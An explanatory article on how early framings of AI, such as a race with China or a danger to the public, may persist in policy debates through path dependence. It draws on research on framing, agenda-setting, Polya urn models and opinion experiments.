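# Path dependence in framing and agenda-setting in AI policy debates

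## What are framing, agenda-setting and path dependence?

Path dependence in AI policy is the idea that early descriptions of artificial intelligence, such as a race between the United States and China or a threat to human survival, have shaped later argument and law partly because they came early. The idea draws on separate fields of research. Framing researchers, who work mostly in psychology and communication studies, study how the description of an issue changes what people want done about it. Agenda-setting researchers study which issues get attention from the public or from government. Economists first used the theory of path dependence to explain how a technology with an early lead can take over a market even if it isn't the best one available. Political scientists later applied it to parties, welfare states and laws.

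Suppose a company announces an AI model that finds unknown security flaws in common software faster than any team of human experts. A business minister can present this as an economic opportunity, arguing that local firms will sell safer products and that the country should host the data centres. The matching policy is subsidy, training and light rules, run by the economy ministry. A defence minister can present it as a contest with China, in which Chinese laboratories will have a similar model within months and the side that gets there first can break into the other's networks. The government then restricts exports of advanced chips, guards the company's secrets and signs military contracts, and responsibility moves to the defence ministry. A third politician can present it as a danger to the public, because criminals will use the model to attack hospitals. The matching policy is testing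 before release, perhaps a licence, and liability for damage, with a safety regulator or the interior ministry in charge.

Nobody in the example has lied, and they all accept the same facts about the model. Real governments divide responsibilities less neatly. The US Commerce Department promotes American business, administers export controls on chips and, from 2023, housed the government's AI safety institute, so one department has used all of these descriptions. But the choice of office still matters to people who want a particular outcome. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes "venue shopping", which means moving an issue from one forum to another in search of an audience that will accept one's definition of the problem.

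### What a frame is

Most researchers start from the definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." so as to promote a particular view. Salient here means easier to notice, find meaning in and remember. According to Entman, frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. His running example was the Cold War frame in American news. Under that frame, the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgment was that the rebels were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

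The software example already gives a problem and a remedy for each description, but the descriptions differ most in cause and moral judgment. If the model is described as an economic opportunity, the cause is whatever slows its use, such as a shortage of skilled workers or overcautious rules, and the wrong is wasted prosperity. If it is described as part of a contest with China, the cause is a rival government, and the wrong is failing the nation by falling behind. If it is described as a danger to the public, the cause is the company that chose to release it, and the wrong is that hospital patients bear a risk they never agreed to. The same company is therefore a benefactor in the first description, a national asset in the second and a culprit in the third.

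A frame need not perform all four functions, and a single sentence can perform several. Entman also located frames in the mind of the communicator, the text, the mind of the receiver and the surrounding culture. A researcher who counts the word "race" in a thousand speeches has found a frame in texts, but needs other evidence to show whether it changed what anyone thought. Entman warned that people read through habits of thought they already have and can miss even a heavily stressed idea.

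Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that framing can influence people. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same options in terms of deaths. The certain programme now meant that 400 people would die, and its support fell to 22 percent.

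That is a large effect, but it is not a very good model of AI policy, because the two versions of the disease problem are logically equivalent, as anyone who did the subtraction would see. "AI is a contest with China" and "AI is a danger to the public" are different claims, and each brings in considerations that the other leaves out. A closer parallel, also in Entman's article, is survey research on AIDS by Paul Sniderman and colleagues. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The respondents held both values and the question brought one of them to mind, so they were not making an arithmetic error. This second kind of framing effect, in which opinions change depending on which considerations a message stresses, is the kind that bears on AI.

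Frames are distinct from the facts reported with them. The same fact can fit several frames, as the company's announcement did, and a critic can add awkward facts to a news story without changing its frame. Entman thought journalists did this constantly because they mistook scattering some opposing facts through a story for challenging its dominant frame. Frames still depend on factual claims, though. The contest with China, for example, depends on a claim about how close Chinese laboratories are, which anyone can check against the evidence. Frames can therefore be well or badly supported, and some may last because they are right.

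A term is a word or phrase, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). People can use the same term and still disagree about the important questions. Some terms, however, carry a frame. Entman's example, borrowed from the sociologist William Gamson, is "affirmative action". Once such a term has become standard, a speaker who avoids it risks losing credibility or not being understood. A slogan is a phrase made to be repeated, such as "win the AI race". It usually conveys a frame without stating the cause or the moral judgment. A government can easily replace "win the race" with "secure our lead" without changing its view of the problem, so the disappearance of a slogan is weak evidence that a frame has gone.

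### Getting on the agenda

Framing concerns how people see an issue once it has their attention, while agenda-setting concerns whether it gets their attention. Researchers use "agenda-setting" in two senses, one about the public and one about government, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, published by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw in 1972, launched research on the public agenda. It tested the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw compared voters' concerns with news coverage in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential election. Between 18 September and 6 October, interviewers asked 100 registered voters who had not yet committed to a candidate which two or three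 matters the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over nearly the same weeks, the researchers coded the political content of the five newspapers, two news magazines and two television networks that supplied almost all of the town's political information.

The emphasis the media gave to the main issues correlated almost perfectly with the emphasis voters gave them, at 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones.

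These figures compare how voters as a group ranked five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), so they reveal little about how any individual voter thought. They also average over large differences between outlets. For major stories, the correlation with voters was 0.96 for the *New York Times* and only 0.30 for *Time* and *Newsweek*. And as McCombs and Shaw acknowledged, a correlation cannot show whether the media influenced voters. Voters and editors may have been reacting to the same war and the same riots, or editors may have been printing what readers already cared about. McCombs and Shaw answered that few voters had any view of national politics except through the media, and that none of the nine sources came from Chapel Hill, so the town's voters could hardly have dictated the coverage. The first answer is weaker than it looks, because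 a voter with a son in Vietnam did not need a newspaper to rank foreign policy highly.

If voters only took in news about the candidate they favoured, their priorities should have followed coverage of that candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, they followed the news as a whole more closely. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount how research in this tradition later moved towards framing, from studying the prominence of issues to studying which attributes of an issue the media make prominent.

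Public attention to an issue does not automatically lead to government attention. Signé cites research by the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2024) on whether attention to AI on social media shapes the agenda of the US Congress. Schiff found that public attention came before congressional attention, but influenced it only when people were discussing AI's economic side. Discussion of AI ethics had no such influence, even though policymakers paid increasing attention to ethics over the period. If that is right, framing partly determines which public concerns reach the government's agenda.

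### Kingdon's three streams

The usual starting point on government agenda-setting is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon wanted to explain how governments choose what to work on when there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. His model has three "streams" that run through government side by side and mostly independently.

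In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they ought to solve. A disaster or a run of complaints about an existing programme may draw their attention to it, but many bad conditions are never seen this way. In the policy stream, specialists in ministries, universities, think tanks and companies slowly develop proposals. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe ideas whirling about in a "policy primeval soup" and "softening" over time, until a large and scattered community of experts finds them technically and politically workable. The politics stream includes elections, changes of public mood, pressure from interest groups and turnover in office.

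An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams meet during a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Someone usually has to join the streams, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put time, energy and resources into a change they want. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that policy entrepreneurs typically demonstrate a link between the solution they prefer and a problem that has caught people's attention.

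The software example can illustrate the whole sequence. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, and the interior minister has to answer for it on television (problem). Four years earlier, a research institute wrote a plan for licensing advanced AI models for different reasons, and it has been revising the plan since (policy). A new government has just taken office and wants to look decisive (politics). The institute's director rings the minister and says that a licence would have prevented the attack. The solution is older than the problem, and the phone call is an act of framing. A cybersecurity firm could ring the same minister and say that the real problem was the hospital's outdated software, and a defence contractor could say that the attackers were Chinese. Whoever has a proposal ready and reaches the minister first has an advantage, and this is one place where an early description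 could have lasting effects.

Signé, however, reports the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that crises do not open windows by themselves; much depends on whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. An issue can also reach the agenda without leading to a decision, so later scholars distinguished the window for getting attention from the window for getting a decision. Others have added a role that Kingdon left vague, the "problem broker", who works to have a condition recognised as a public problem without promoting a particular solution. Large technology companies may play most of these roles at once. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process*, apply Kingdon's model to generative AI, which produces text and images, and treat the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT as a focusing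 event that sped up the concentration of power in those companies. In Signé's summary of their argument, the companies promote some AI problems over others, offer their own platforms as the solution and pay for lobbying and research.

The model's weakness is that it fits nearly everything. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it or its main restatements, and only 334 that announced in their abstracts that they were applying it. Critics complain that even those who apply it use the same words for different things. An analyst who knows how a story ended can nearly always find three streams and a window in it. The model is best taken as a list of places to look, and it has less to offer on why the same description of a problem should survive one window after another. (A rival theory, punctuated equilibrium, addresses long periods of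 stability more directly.)

### Path dependence, and why it is more than history

Path dependence is a process in which early events change later outcomes because each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. In AI policy, the claim is that advocates, officials and lawmakers kept to early frames, above all the race with China, partly because others had already adopted them, and that a different early frame could have led to different arguments and laws.

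Path dependence has a broad and a narrow meaning, which the political scientist Paul Pierson distinguished in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). In the broad sense, it means only that earlier events affect later ones. For example, if a trade union has organised 40 percent of its potential members, it matters a great deal whether the figure used to be 100 percent or 10 percent. But nothing in that example pushes the union further in the same direction, and an early event can also provoke a reaction against itself. Pierson preferred the narrower, stronger sense, in which the option already chosen becomes more attractive relative to the alternatives and harder to leave. The economist and political scientist Scott Page was blunter about the broad sense, writing in *Path Dependence* (2006) that the term had become "a trendy way to say that history matters"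 and had lost its analytic use.

Entman had described something close to path dependence in the narrow sense in news coverage before the Gulf War of 1991. American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or to try sanctions first and then probably go to war. Hardly any of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so by the conventions of journalism it was not news. Negotiation therefore won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it. Each round of silence made the next more likely, which is the kind of mechanism that a claim of path dependence needs.

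Showing path dependence requires identifying a mechanism, because a frame can persist for many reasons. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied how the European Parliament talked about AI between 2020 and 2024, while it was working on the EU's AI Act. *How the European Parliament discussed AI* (2026), published by CAIS, the German research centre where Goldmann works, reports that the Parliament's narratives stayed remarkably stable and that even ChatGPT made little difference to them. One of the most persistent was that government can manage AI effectively through coordinated regulation. That narrative may have lasted because of early habits of speech. But a parliament that is writing a regulation also has an obvious interest in believing that regulation works, and the belief may have been correct. Similarly, the frame of a race with China may have lasted because it came first, because it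 is accurate, or because it is useful to the people who repeat it. A mixture of these is likelier than any one alone.

### A short chronology

The White House under Barack Obama published a report on preparing for AI in October 2016. Canada launched what most lists count as the first national AI strategy in March 2017, China followed that July with a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Donald Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019. Schiff observed in *Looking through a policy window* that by the start of the 2020s dozens of countries had put forward preliminary strategies but relatively few had adopted formal regulation. In the United States, early AI policymaking "appeared bipartisan", according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later Joe Biden signed an order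 that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the technology's risks. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in July his administration published an action plan titled *Winning the Race*. In 2026 American politicians have been fighting over whether federal law should override state AI laws, how tightly to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and whether to pause or ban work on the most powerful systems.

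## What could keep an early frame in place?

For an early frame to last because it was early, each use of it has to make the next use more likely. Economists call this property increasing returns. Pierson explained it using the Polya urn, a thought experiment from probability theory that is the standard model of such a process.

### The Polya urn

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. Each red ball represents a speech that describes AI as a contest between countries, and each black ball represents one that describes it as a danger to the public. Under this rule, each new speaker picks up a frame with a probability equal to that frame's share of all earlier speeches.

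The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red next is 2/3. The chance of adding a red ball always equals the current share of red balls, so the expected share after any number of further draws equals the current share. A red first draw therefore raises red's expected long-run share from 1/2 to 2/3.

Just before the hundredth draw, the urn holds 101 balls. If about half are red, drawing red raises the expected share of red from 50 percent to roughly 50.5 percent. The hundredth speaker has about one thirty-fourth of the first speaker's influence.

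An expected share is an average over many urns, though, and a single urn can end up far from it. Pierson notes that if we filled the urn a hundred times, we would probably get a hundred different mixtures. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. Even when the first draw is red, red ends up with less than half the balls one time in four. In this model, a first mover (whoever defines the issue before rivals do) is likely but not certain to end up ahead.

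The plain urn is also a worse model of history than it looks because, as Page points out, its contents don't show the order of past draws. Three red draws followed by a black one have a probability of 1/20, and so does a black draw followed by three red ones. Both sequences leave four red balls and two black, so the odds for later draws are the same. Page calls such processes "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path", because they depend on which events happened but not on their order. People who say that an early frame shaped AI policy usually think order matters too, such as whether a frame arrived before or after a government set up its AI office.

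### From a lead to lock-in

The plain urn settles at some mixture, say 63 percent red and 37 percent black, and keeps producing both colours in those proportions, so neither gains a monopoly. This may fairly describe a debate in which several frames coexist for years, but it isn't lock-in, where leaving the established option is harder than keeping it. Lock-in needs the extra assumption that beyond some point the weaker option stops being a real choice.

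In Page's variants of the urn, the outcome depends heavily on the rule. In two of them, someone removes the losing colour entirely.

| Urn | Rule | Effect of a red first draw | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Polya | Add a ball of the colour drawn | Red's expected share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 | Any mixture |
| Balancing | Add a ball of the opposite colour | None in the long run | Half red, half black |
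| Cascade | Add nothing; after three draws in a row of one colour, remove the other | Red's chance of taking over rises from 1/2 to 4/7 | One colour only |
| Founder | Remove the other colour after the first draw | Red takes over for certain | One colour only |

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a reason why an early lead might last. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, economists had known since Alfred Marshall in 1890 that a market with increasing returns might go to whichever firm got a good start, but they could not predict which firm that would be. Arthur treated the market's growth as a sequence of chance events. His 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can lock the whole economy into one technology, which may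 not be the most efficient and which ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily dislodge.

The same logic applies to frames, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose advocacy groups arrive in a capital one at a time, and half prefer the contest frame while half prefer the public danger frame. Using its preferred frame is worth 10 points to a group, and using the other is worth 1. Each group already using a frame adds another point to its value, because newcomers who use it gain allies, reports to quote and journalists who know the words. While the two frames have similar numbers of users, each new group uses the one it prefers. Once one frame leads by ten groups, every later group does better by adopting it, even if it prefers the other.

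The mathematics is the same as for a gambler who plays until one side is broke. The first group to arrive raises its frame's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, but the fortieth group also moves that chance by five points if the contest is still open. Lock-in takes a hundred arrivals on average. Being first therefore matters much less than in the plain urn, and the outcome depends on which frame reaches the ten-group lead. Discussions of first movers in AI policy often confuse being first with reaching that lead. If the gambler's model is closer to the truth, the people who coined a description of AI matter less than the people who were ahead when governments began to hire staff and write budgets.

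In the terms of *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, which analyzes the same process, the ten-group lead is an "absorbing" barrier, because a lead that reaches it never falls back below it. If returns diminish instead, the barriers are "reflecting". A large lead then pushes newcomers towards the other option, and the starting point does not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Frames could plausibly have diminishing returns too. Once a hundred think tanks have published reports on the contest with China, the next one may get more attention by writing about something else.

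### Why politics may be prone to increasing returns

Arthur listed four features that give a technology increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from choosing what others choose, and expectations about which option will win. Pierson argued that these features are abundant in politics, for four reasons specific to politics. Pierson mainly discussed parties, institutions and policies, so applying each part of the argument to frames requires an extra step.

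Politics depends on *collective action*. A worker with a bad boss can change jobs, but a citizen who wants a new law needs thousands of others to want it too. Since coming second in politics often wins nothing, people try to back whatever they expect others to back. Organisations that get through the difficulty of starting up tend to last. Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American associations that had ever enrolled more than one percent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above that level for at least five decades.

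A coalition's shared vocabulary plays the same role for frames. Suppose doctors, trade unions and parents' groups form an alliance against dangerous AI models. They disagree about most things and spend months agreeing on the phrase "public danger". A member who later thinks "corporate negligence" is more accurate would have to reopen those negotiations to change the phrase, and the doctors might leave. Journalists and officials will also have learned the old phrase by then.

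Politics is also *dense with institutions*. Laws and public bodies bind even people who object to them, and everyone adapts by acquiring the skills and contacts that the existing arrangements reward. For example, a defence ministry that accepts the contest frame may open an office to follow Chinese AI, with its own budget and forty analysts who read Mandarin and understand the chip supply chain. Those analysts will write about China because they know how to and are funded to do so. If a new minister decides that the real problem is hospital security, the analysts will have the wrong skills for it. Writing a frame's terms into law works the same way, but more strongly.

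A group with *political power* can change the rules in its own favour and turn a small advantage into a large one. The ministry that wins responsibility for AI also chooses the advisory committee, commissions the studies and decides which experts to invite. Pierson adds that such imbalances become harder to see as they grow, because people who expect to lose stop resisting. A lack of objections to a frame in the official record may therefore reflect either agreement or resignation.

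Lastly, politics is *complex and opaque*. Businesses can use prices and profits to detect their mistakes, but governments pursue several goals at once, the results come late, and no one can be sure which policy caused them. People cope by relying on what Pierson, following earlier researchers, calls "mental maps", and they tend to take in information that fits the map and filter out the rest. Pierson says explicitly that these basic outlooks are path dependent, which makes this the part of the argument closest to framing.

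Regularly published datasets and indices could keep an early frame in place. An institute that ranks countries each year by their chips, researchers and AI investment gives people who frame AI as a contest new figures to cite, and a fall from second place to third makes an easy headline. Unless someone funds an equally regular count of harm to patients, people who frame AI as a public danger have to rely on anecdotes. The rankings can have this effect even if their figures are correct. A mistaken frame is also hard to expose. For example, a defence minister can credit a policy based on the contest frame if China doesn't attack, and say the policy should have been tougher if it does.

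Pierson also thought path dependence was harder to reverse in politics than in markets. Public bodies rarely face competitors that can put them out of business, and constitutions often require more than a simple majority for change. Politicians also have short time horizons. Pierson quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, who refused in 1981 to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem". An official who abandons an established frame immediately confuses allies and leaves staff idle, while any benefit goes to a successor.

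All of this applies imperfectly to frames, because words are easy to change. A minister can drop a phrase from a speech overnight, while changing a constitution may take a two-thirds vote. The things people build around the words are harder to change, so if the theory is right, a frame with offices, budgets and indices behind it should be much harder to replace than one that exists only in speeches. A frame may also be easy to replace when the only obstacle is that everyone has to switch at the same time. Pierson's example of such a switch is Britain's move to metric measures, which the government could coordinate but a market probably could not.

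### Objections

Page's most direct challenge is that increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for path dependence. They aren't sufficient because one option may have such strong advantages that it wins from almost any starting point. A century ago, petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them, and electric cars sold better at first. But most Americans lived in the country, and petrol was much easier to get to a farm than electricity. Page thinks that if we reran history a million times, petrol would win nearly every time. The contest frame may be similar. Its users may have gained from each other's work at every step, but it might have become dominant whoever spoke first, because two large rival states were developing the same technology.

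Page also argues that constraints cause the path dependence usually attributed to increasing returns. In one of Page's examples, a salesman visits five people in random order, offering one of two kinds of typewriter each time. If each sale of one kind makes that kind more useful to everybody and doesn't affect the other kind, all five people eventually own both, whatever the order of sales. If each sale instead makes the *rival* kind less useful, the order matters a great deal. Nobody ever buys the second kind if the two keenest buyers both start with the first, but both kinds survive if those buyers start with different ones.

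An official can believe both that AI is a contest with China and that it is a danger to the public, so one frame can become popular without hurting the other. The two compete only for scarce things, such as time in a committee hearing, a place in the one bill likely to pass, or the role of lead ministry. A growing number of speeches about China is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. The evidence would be stronger if those speeches took up hearing time that would otherwise have gone to safety.

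Page's essay also distinguishes processes in which history affects what happens next from those in which it affects where things end up. Where people settled in the American West in 1852 depended on where others had settled in the previous three years, but Americans would probably have settled the West anyway. In AI policy, an early report might determine which phrase a government uses the next year and still make no difference to its policy ten years later. Page cites a theorem about processes that have a limited number of possible states, rules for moving between them that never change, and a way to eventually reach every state from every other. The long-run pattern of such a process is the same wherever it began. To argue that an early frame still matters decades later, a historian has to show that at least one of these conditions failed, for example because a new agency changed the rules.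 Page also describes processes in which only the recent past matters, and news coverage may be one of them.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a different objection. They argued that path dependence matters only if somebody could have avoided the mistake, and that avoidable mistakes are rare because investors profit from backing the option that is better in the long run. Pierson replied that even an unavoidable mistake helps to explain how a society got where it is, and that nobody can patent a better political institution. His reply is stronger for frames than for typewriters, because an analyst who correctly predicts that a popular description of AI will mislead the government has no investment that would profit from the prediction.

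The political scientist Herman Schwartz doubts that path dependence explains institutions. His objection is most convincing where power is involved. Pierson acknowledges that political authority is a different source of path dependence from the ones economists identified. If a ministry keeps a frame in place by deciding who may speak, the ministry's power explains the frame's survival, and its early start may add very little to the explanation. Evidence that the ministry gained its power partly through the frame's early success would support an explanation based on path dependence.

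### When an early frame provokes opposition

An early event can also matter by provoking resistance. Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, distinguished self-reinforcing sequences, in which people keep reproducing a pattern once it exists, from reactive sequences, in which each event responds to the one before. Pierson reserved the term "path dependence" for the first kind, while Mahoney applied it to both.

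In the software example, suppose the defence minister's speech about a contest with China alarms peace groups and engineers who had previously ignored AI. They call for a treaty with China. The minister's supporters reply that nobody could check whether China was complying, and universities set up programmes to study how to check. Ten years later, most people in the debate reject the idea of a contest, but because of the first frame they are still arguing about treaties and inspections, and hardly anyone mentions hospitals.

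Counting words can be a misleading way to measure a frame's success. If an opponent writes "there is no AI race", a simple count of the word "race" will include that as another success for the frame. To distinguish people who are repeating the frame from those who are reacting to it, a researcher has to read how they used the word.

Mahoney also set a stricter standard than most people who use the term. Later events must be highly sensitive to early ones. The early events must be contingent, meaning that earlier conditions can't explain them. Once they have happened, the process must show a kind of inertia. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), an essay on Mahoney's work, gives the example of America's interstate highways. The government favoured cars over trains in the 1950s, and it is now difficult to create a passenger railway that covers its costs. The government could have chosen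 differently at the time, and reversing course is possible but rare.

Mahoney described the inertia as "relatively deterministic", which is too strong for most frames. Pierson described "bounded change", in which people still make real choices, but from a narrower range, until something erodes the mechanism that keeps it narrow. For example, a government could move from subsidising its own laboratories to denying China chips, while hardly considering policies aimed at a different problem.

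### Four tests and two rival explanations

Researchers often call the moment at which one option becomes established a "critical juncture". *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* complains that the literature on such moments lacks a theory of causation, so it is hard to know what anyone means by saying that a particular event was critical for a particular outcome. For a claim about an AI frame, four questions make the meaning definite enough to check:

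1. Were other frames available at the start?
2. Was the choice among them partly accidental?
3. Can anyone show a mechanism that reinforced the chosen frame?
4. Has the frame persisted after the original reasons for it have gone?

A frame was available if people with some access to government were already using it, not just if someone had once published the idea. Accident is harder to establish. A choice was accidental if it depended on something unrelated to the frame's merits, such as which adviser had a report ready that week. Nobody can rerun events to test this, and Pierson admits that arguments of this kind usually have too many variables and too few cases. Comparing countries helps a little, and so does looking at the intermediate steps, which provides more predictions to check.

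To show that a mechanism kept a frame in place, a study has to identify the staff, budget or index involved and show that it came after the frame and helped to sustain it. Ideally, the study would also make a comparison, such as between two similar ministries, only one of which had set up a China office.

Pierson observes that an option can persist long after the factors that first favoured it have disappeared. For example, a government might adopt the contest frame because Chinese laboratories are six months behind, and the gap might then grow to five years. If officials keep the frame without softening it and find new reasons for it, that suggests lock-in, although the new reasons may also be good ones.

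A frame can last without path dependence because it is accurate or because it serves particular interests. If accuracy explains its survival, newcomers who have never read the early reports should arrive at the same description independently, and the frame should gain or lose support as the facts change. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu offers a related alternative to path dependence, which treats successive periods as different solutions to a recurring problem. A government that speaks of a race in two successive decades may have faced the same problem both times.

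If self-interest keeps a frame in place, people should use it more when it brings them money, votes or authority and less when it doesn't, however old the frame is. For example, a chip company that wanted subsidies would talk about competition with China, but it might play that competition down if the government proposed banning its sales to Chinese customers.

Neither rival explanation is fully separate from path dependence, because an early frame can create the conditions that later support it. The forty analysts have an interest in the contest frame because the ministry adopted it and hired them. Two governments that each believe they are in a race may speed up until they are, and the frame is then accurate partly because they adopted it early. The order of events is the best guide in such cases. A company that was lobbying for subsidies before anyone spoke of an AI race points to interest,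 whereas a government office created to win the race points to path dependence.

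## Does the first frame people hear win?

Models of increasing returns describe advocates who watch what other advocates are doing. Claims about first movers often rest on a simpler idea, that the first description a person hears sticks and makes later ones harder to accept. Psychologists call this a primacy effect. When the latest message has more influence, they call it a recency effect. Experiments have found both, and which one occurs seems to depend mostly on what people do between the two messages.

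### When the latest message wins

People in a typical framing experiment get one message and then give their opinion. In one classic experiment, people who had just read an editorial about free speech were more willing to let a hate group hold a public rally than people who had read one about risks to public safety. An experiment like this can't show whether the order of messages matters, because each person hears only one side. When people hear strong versions of both sides together, the effects tend to cancel out.

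In real policy debates, people usually hear the two sides at different times. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman imitated this in experiments published in 2010. The experiments covered limits on urban growth and the Patriot Act, an American security law passed after the attacks of September 2001. Participants read a message on one side and, in many cases, later read a message on the other. For example, some first read that limits on growth would preserve open space, and later that the limits would make housing more expensive.

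Most participants followed the later message. People who had first read about open space came to oppose the limits after reading about housing costs. Chong and Druckman attributed this to earlier arguments becoming harder to recall over days or weeks, so that the newest one counts for more. The effect was weaker for the Patriot Act, and participants who formed a strong opinion straight after the first message mostly kept it. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese also found recency effects in a news-framing experiment with 1,324 participants.

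On this evidence alone, early frames would have little lasting effect on public opinion, and people who described AI to the public in 2017 would have no advantage over people who described it last week.

### When people choose what to read

In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (2012), Druckman, Fein and Leeper suspected that the design of these experiments had helped produce the recency effect. Participants read what the researchers gave them and usually learned nothing about the issue in between. Some researchers chose obscure issues, such as the regulation of hog farms, so that outside news would not interfere. But outside a laboratory, people who become interested in an issue can read more about it.

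The new experiment was about whether the US government should provide health insurance for everyone. It ran from November 2010 to February 2011, within a year of Barack Obama signing a major health care law. The 547 participants, who were students at Northwestern University and other adults from the area, took part in four weekly sessions. One message favoured government insurance and stressed inequality, such as the worse care that poor and black Americans receive, while the other opposed it and stressed costs. A separate group of 54 people had rated the two messages about equally effective.

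In the first session, some participants read two articles using the inequality frame and others read two using the costs frame. In the fourth session, they read two articles using the opposite frame. The researchers varied the two sessions in between:

- One set of participants read eight articles a week on unrelated subjects, such as 3-D films.
- Another set read four unrelated articles and four more that repeated the first frame.
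- A third set had 15 minutes a week with a website of 35 articles, and could read whichever they liked or none at all. Four articles used the same frame as the participant's first session and four used the opposite one. The rest covered health care from other angles, other political issues or non-political subjects.

Across the 11 groups, some participants read one article from each side at the start, and others read nothing about health care in either the first or last session. Participants gave their opinion on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more support for government insurance.

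| Between the messages | First frame | Support after first frame | Support after opposite frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | Inequality | 5.43 | 4.47 |
| Unrelated articles | Costs | 3.75 | 5.35 |
| First frame repeated | Inequality | 5.63 | 5.40 |
| First frame repeated | Costs | 3.50 | 3.82 |
| Free choice of articles | Inequality | 5.56 | 5.19 |
| Free choice of articles | Costs | 3.74 | 3.95 |

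The group that read nothing about health care scored 4.90 at the start and 4.95 at the end.

The first two rows reproduce Chong and Druckman's result. When people read nothing relevant in between, they changed sides, and those who read about inequality last finished 0.88 points more supportive than those who read about costs last.

In the other four rows, the first frame won. Among people who could choose their articles, those who read the inequality message first finished 1.24 points above those who read the costs message first, although both groups had read both messages by then. The gap had been 1.82 points after the first session, so about two-thirds of it remained after three weeks and a direct reply. Where the researchers repeated the first frame, about three-quarters of the gap remained. Druckman and colleagues call the two patterns nearly identical.

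That slightly overstates the result. People who began with inequality and then chose their own reading ended at 5.19, which is not significantly different from the 4.95 of people who had read nothing about health care. The clearer evidence that free reading preserves a first frame comes from the people who began with costs. The two groups that received opposing frames and chose their own articles were also small, with 43 or 44 people each.

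People who read both sides in the first session barely changed their opinions, whatever they did afterwards. In this experiment, an early frame had an advantage only if people heard it alone for a while. A rival's reply on the same day removed that advantage, but after three weeks people had already made up their minds. First movers in AI policy should therefore have gained most where nobody answered them promptly.

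### Why the first frame held

Druckman and colleagues attribute the result to motivated reasoning, the tendency to seek information that supports one's existing beliefs and to find fault with the rest. In their account, people form an opinion from the first message, and that opinion shapes what they read. The reading makes them more certain, so they reject the later message.

Most of these steps appear in the data. People who began with the inequality frame opened about one more article on inequality than on costs in each of the two middle sessions. People who began with the costs frame opened more articles on costs, by 0.70 in the first of these sessions and 0.84 in the second. People who began with both frames or neither had no noticeable preference.

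Certainty rose as well. Among those who began with inequality and then chose their reading, average certainty rose from 3.34 to 4.44. The article describes the certainty scale as having five points in one place and seven in another, so the size of this rise is hard to judge. Certainty hardly changed among people who read only unrelated articles. People who had searched or had heard the first frame repeated rated the opposing articles in the last session as less effective than other participants did.

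The role of people's own search for articles is the least convincing part of the explanation. People who could choose freely opened more than eight articles per session, but on average only about one of them used either of the two health care frames. The bias amounts to roughly one article a week, while the repetition groups read four. It would be surprising if so little extra reading had almost the same effect as repetition. One possible reason is that people think harder about articles they have chosen. But once their initial opinion was taken into account, people's choices in the second session had no detectable link to their final opinion, and their choices in the third session had only a weak one.

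People who had read both sides at the start and then searched evenly also became more certain, so one-sided reading wasn't necessary for certainty to rise. Perhaps any time spent on a subject hardens the opinion a person already has. If so, balanced news coverage would do less to undo an early frame than editors might hope. The experiment can't settle this, because no group read one side first and then had to read a balanced selection. Druckman and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't properly test whether certainty caused the resistance, because they didn't manipulate certainty directly.

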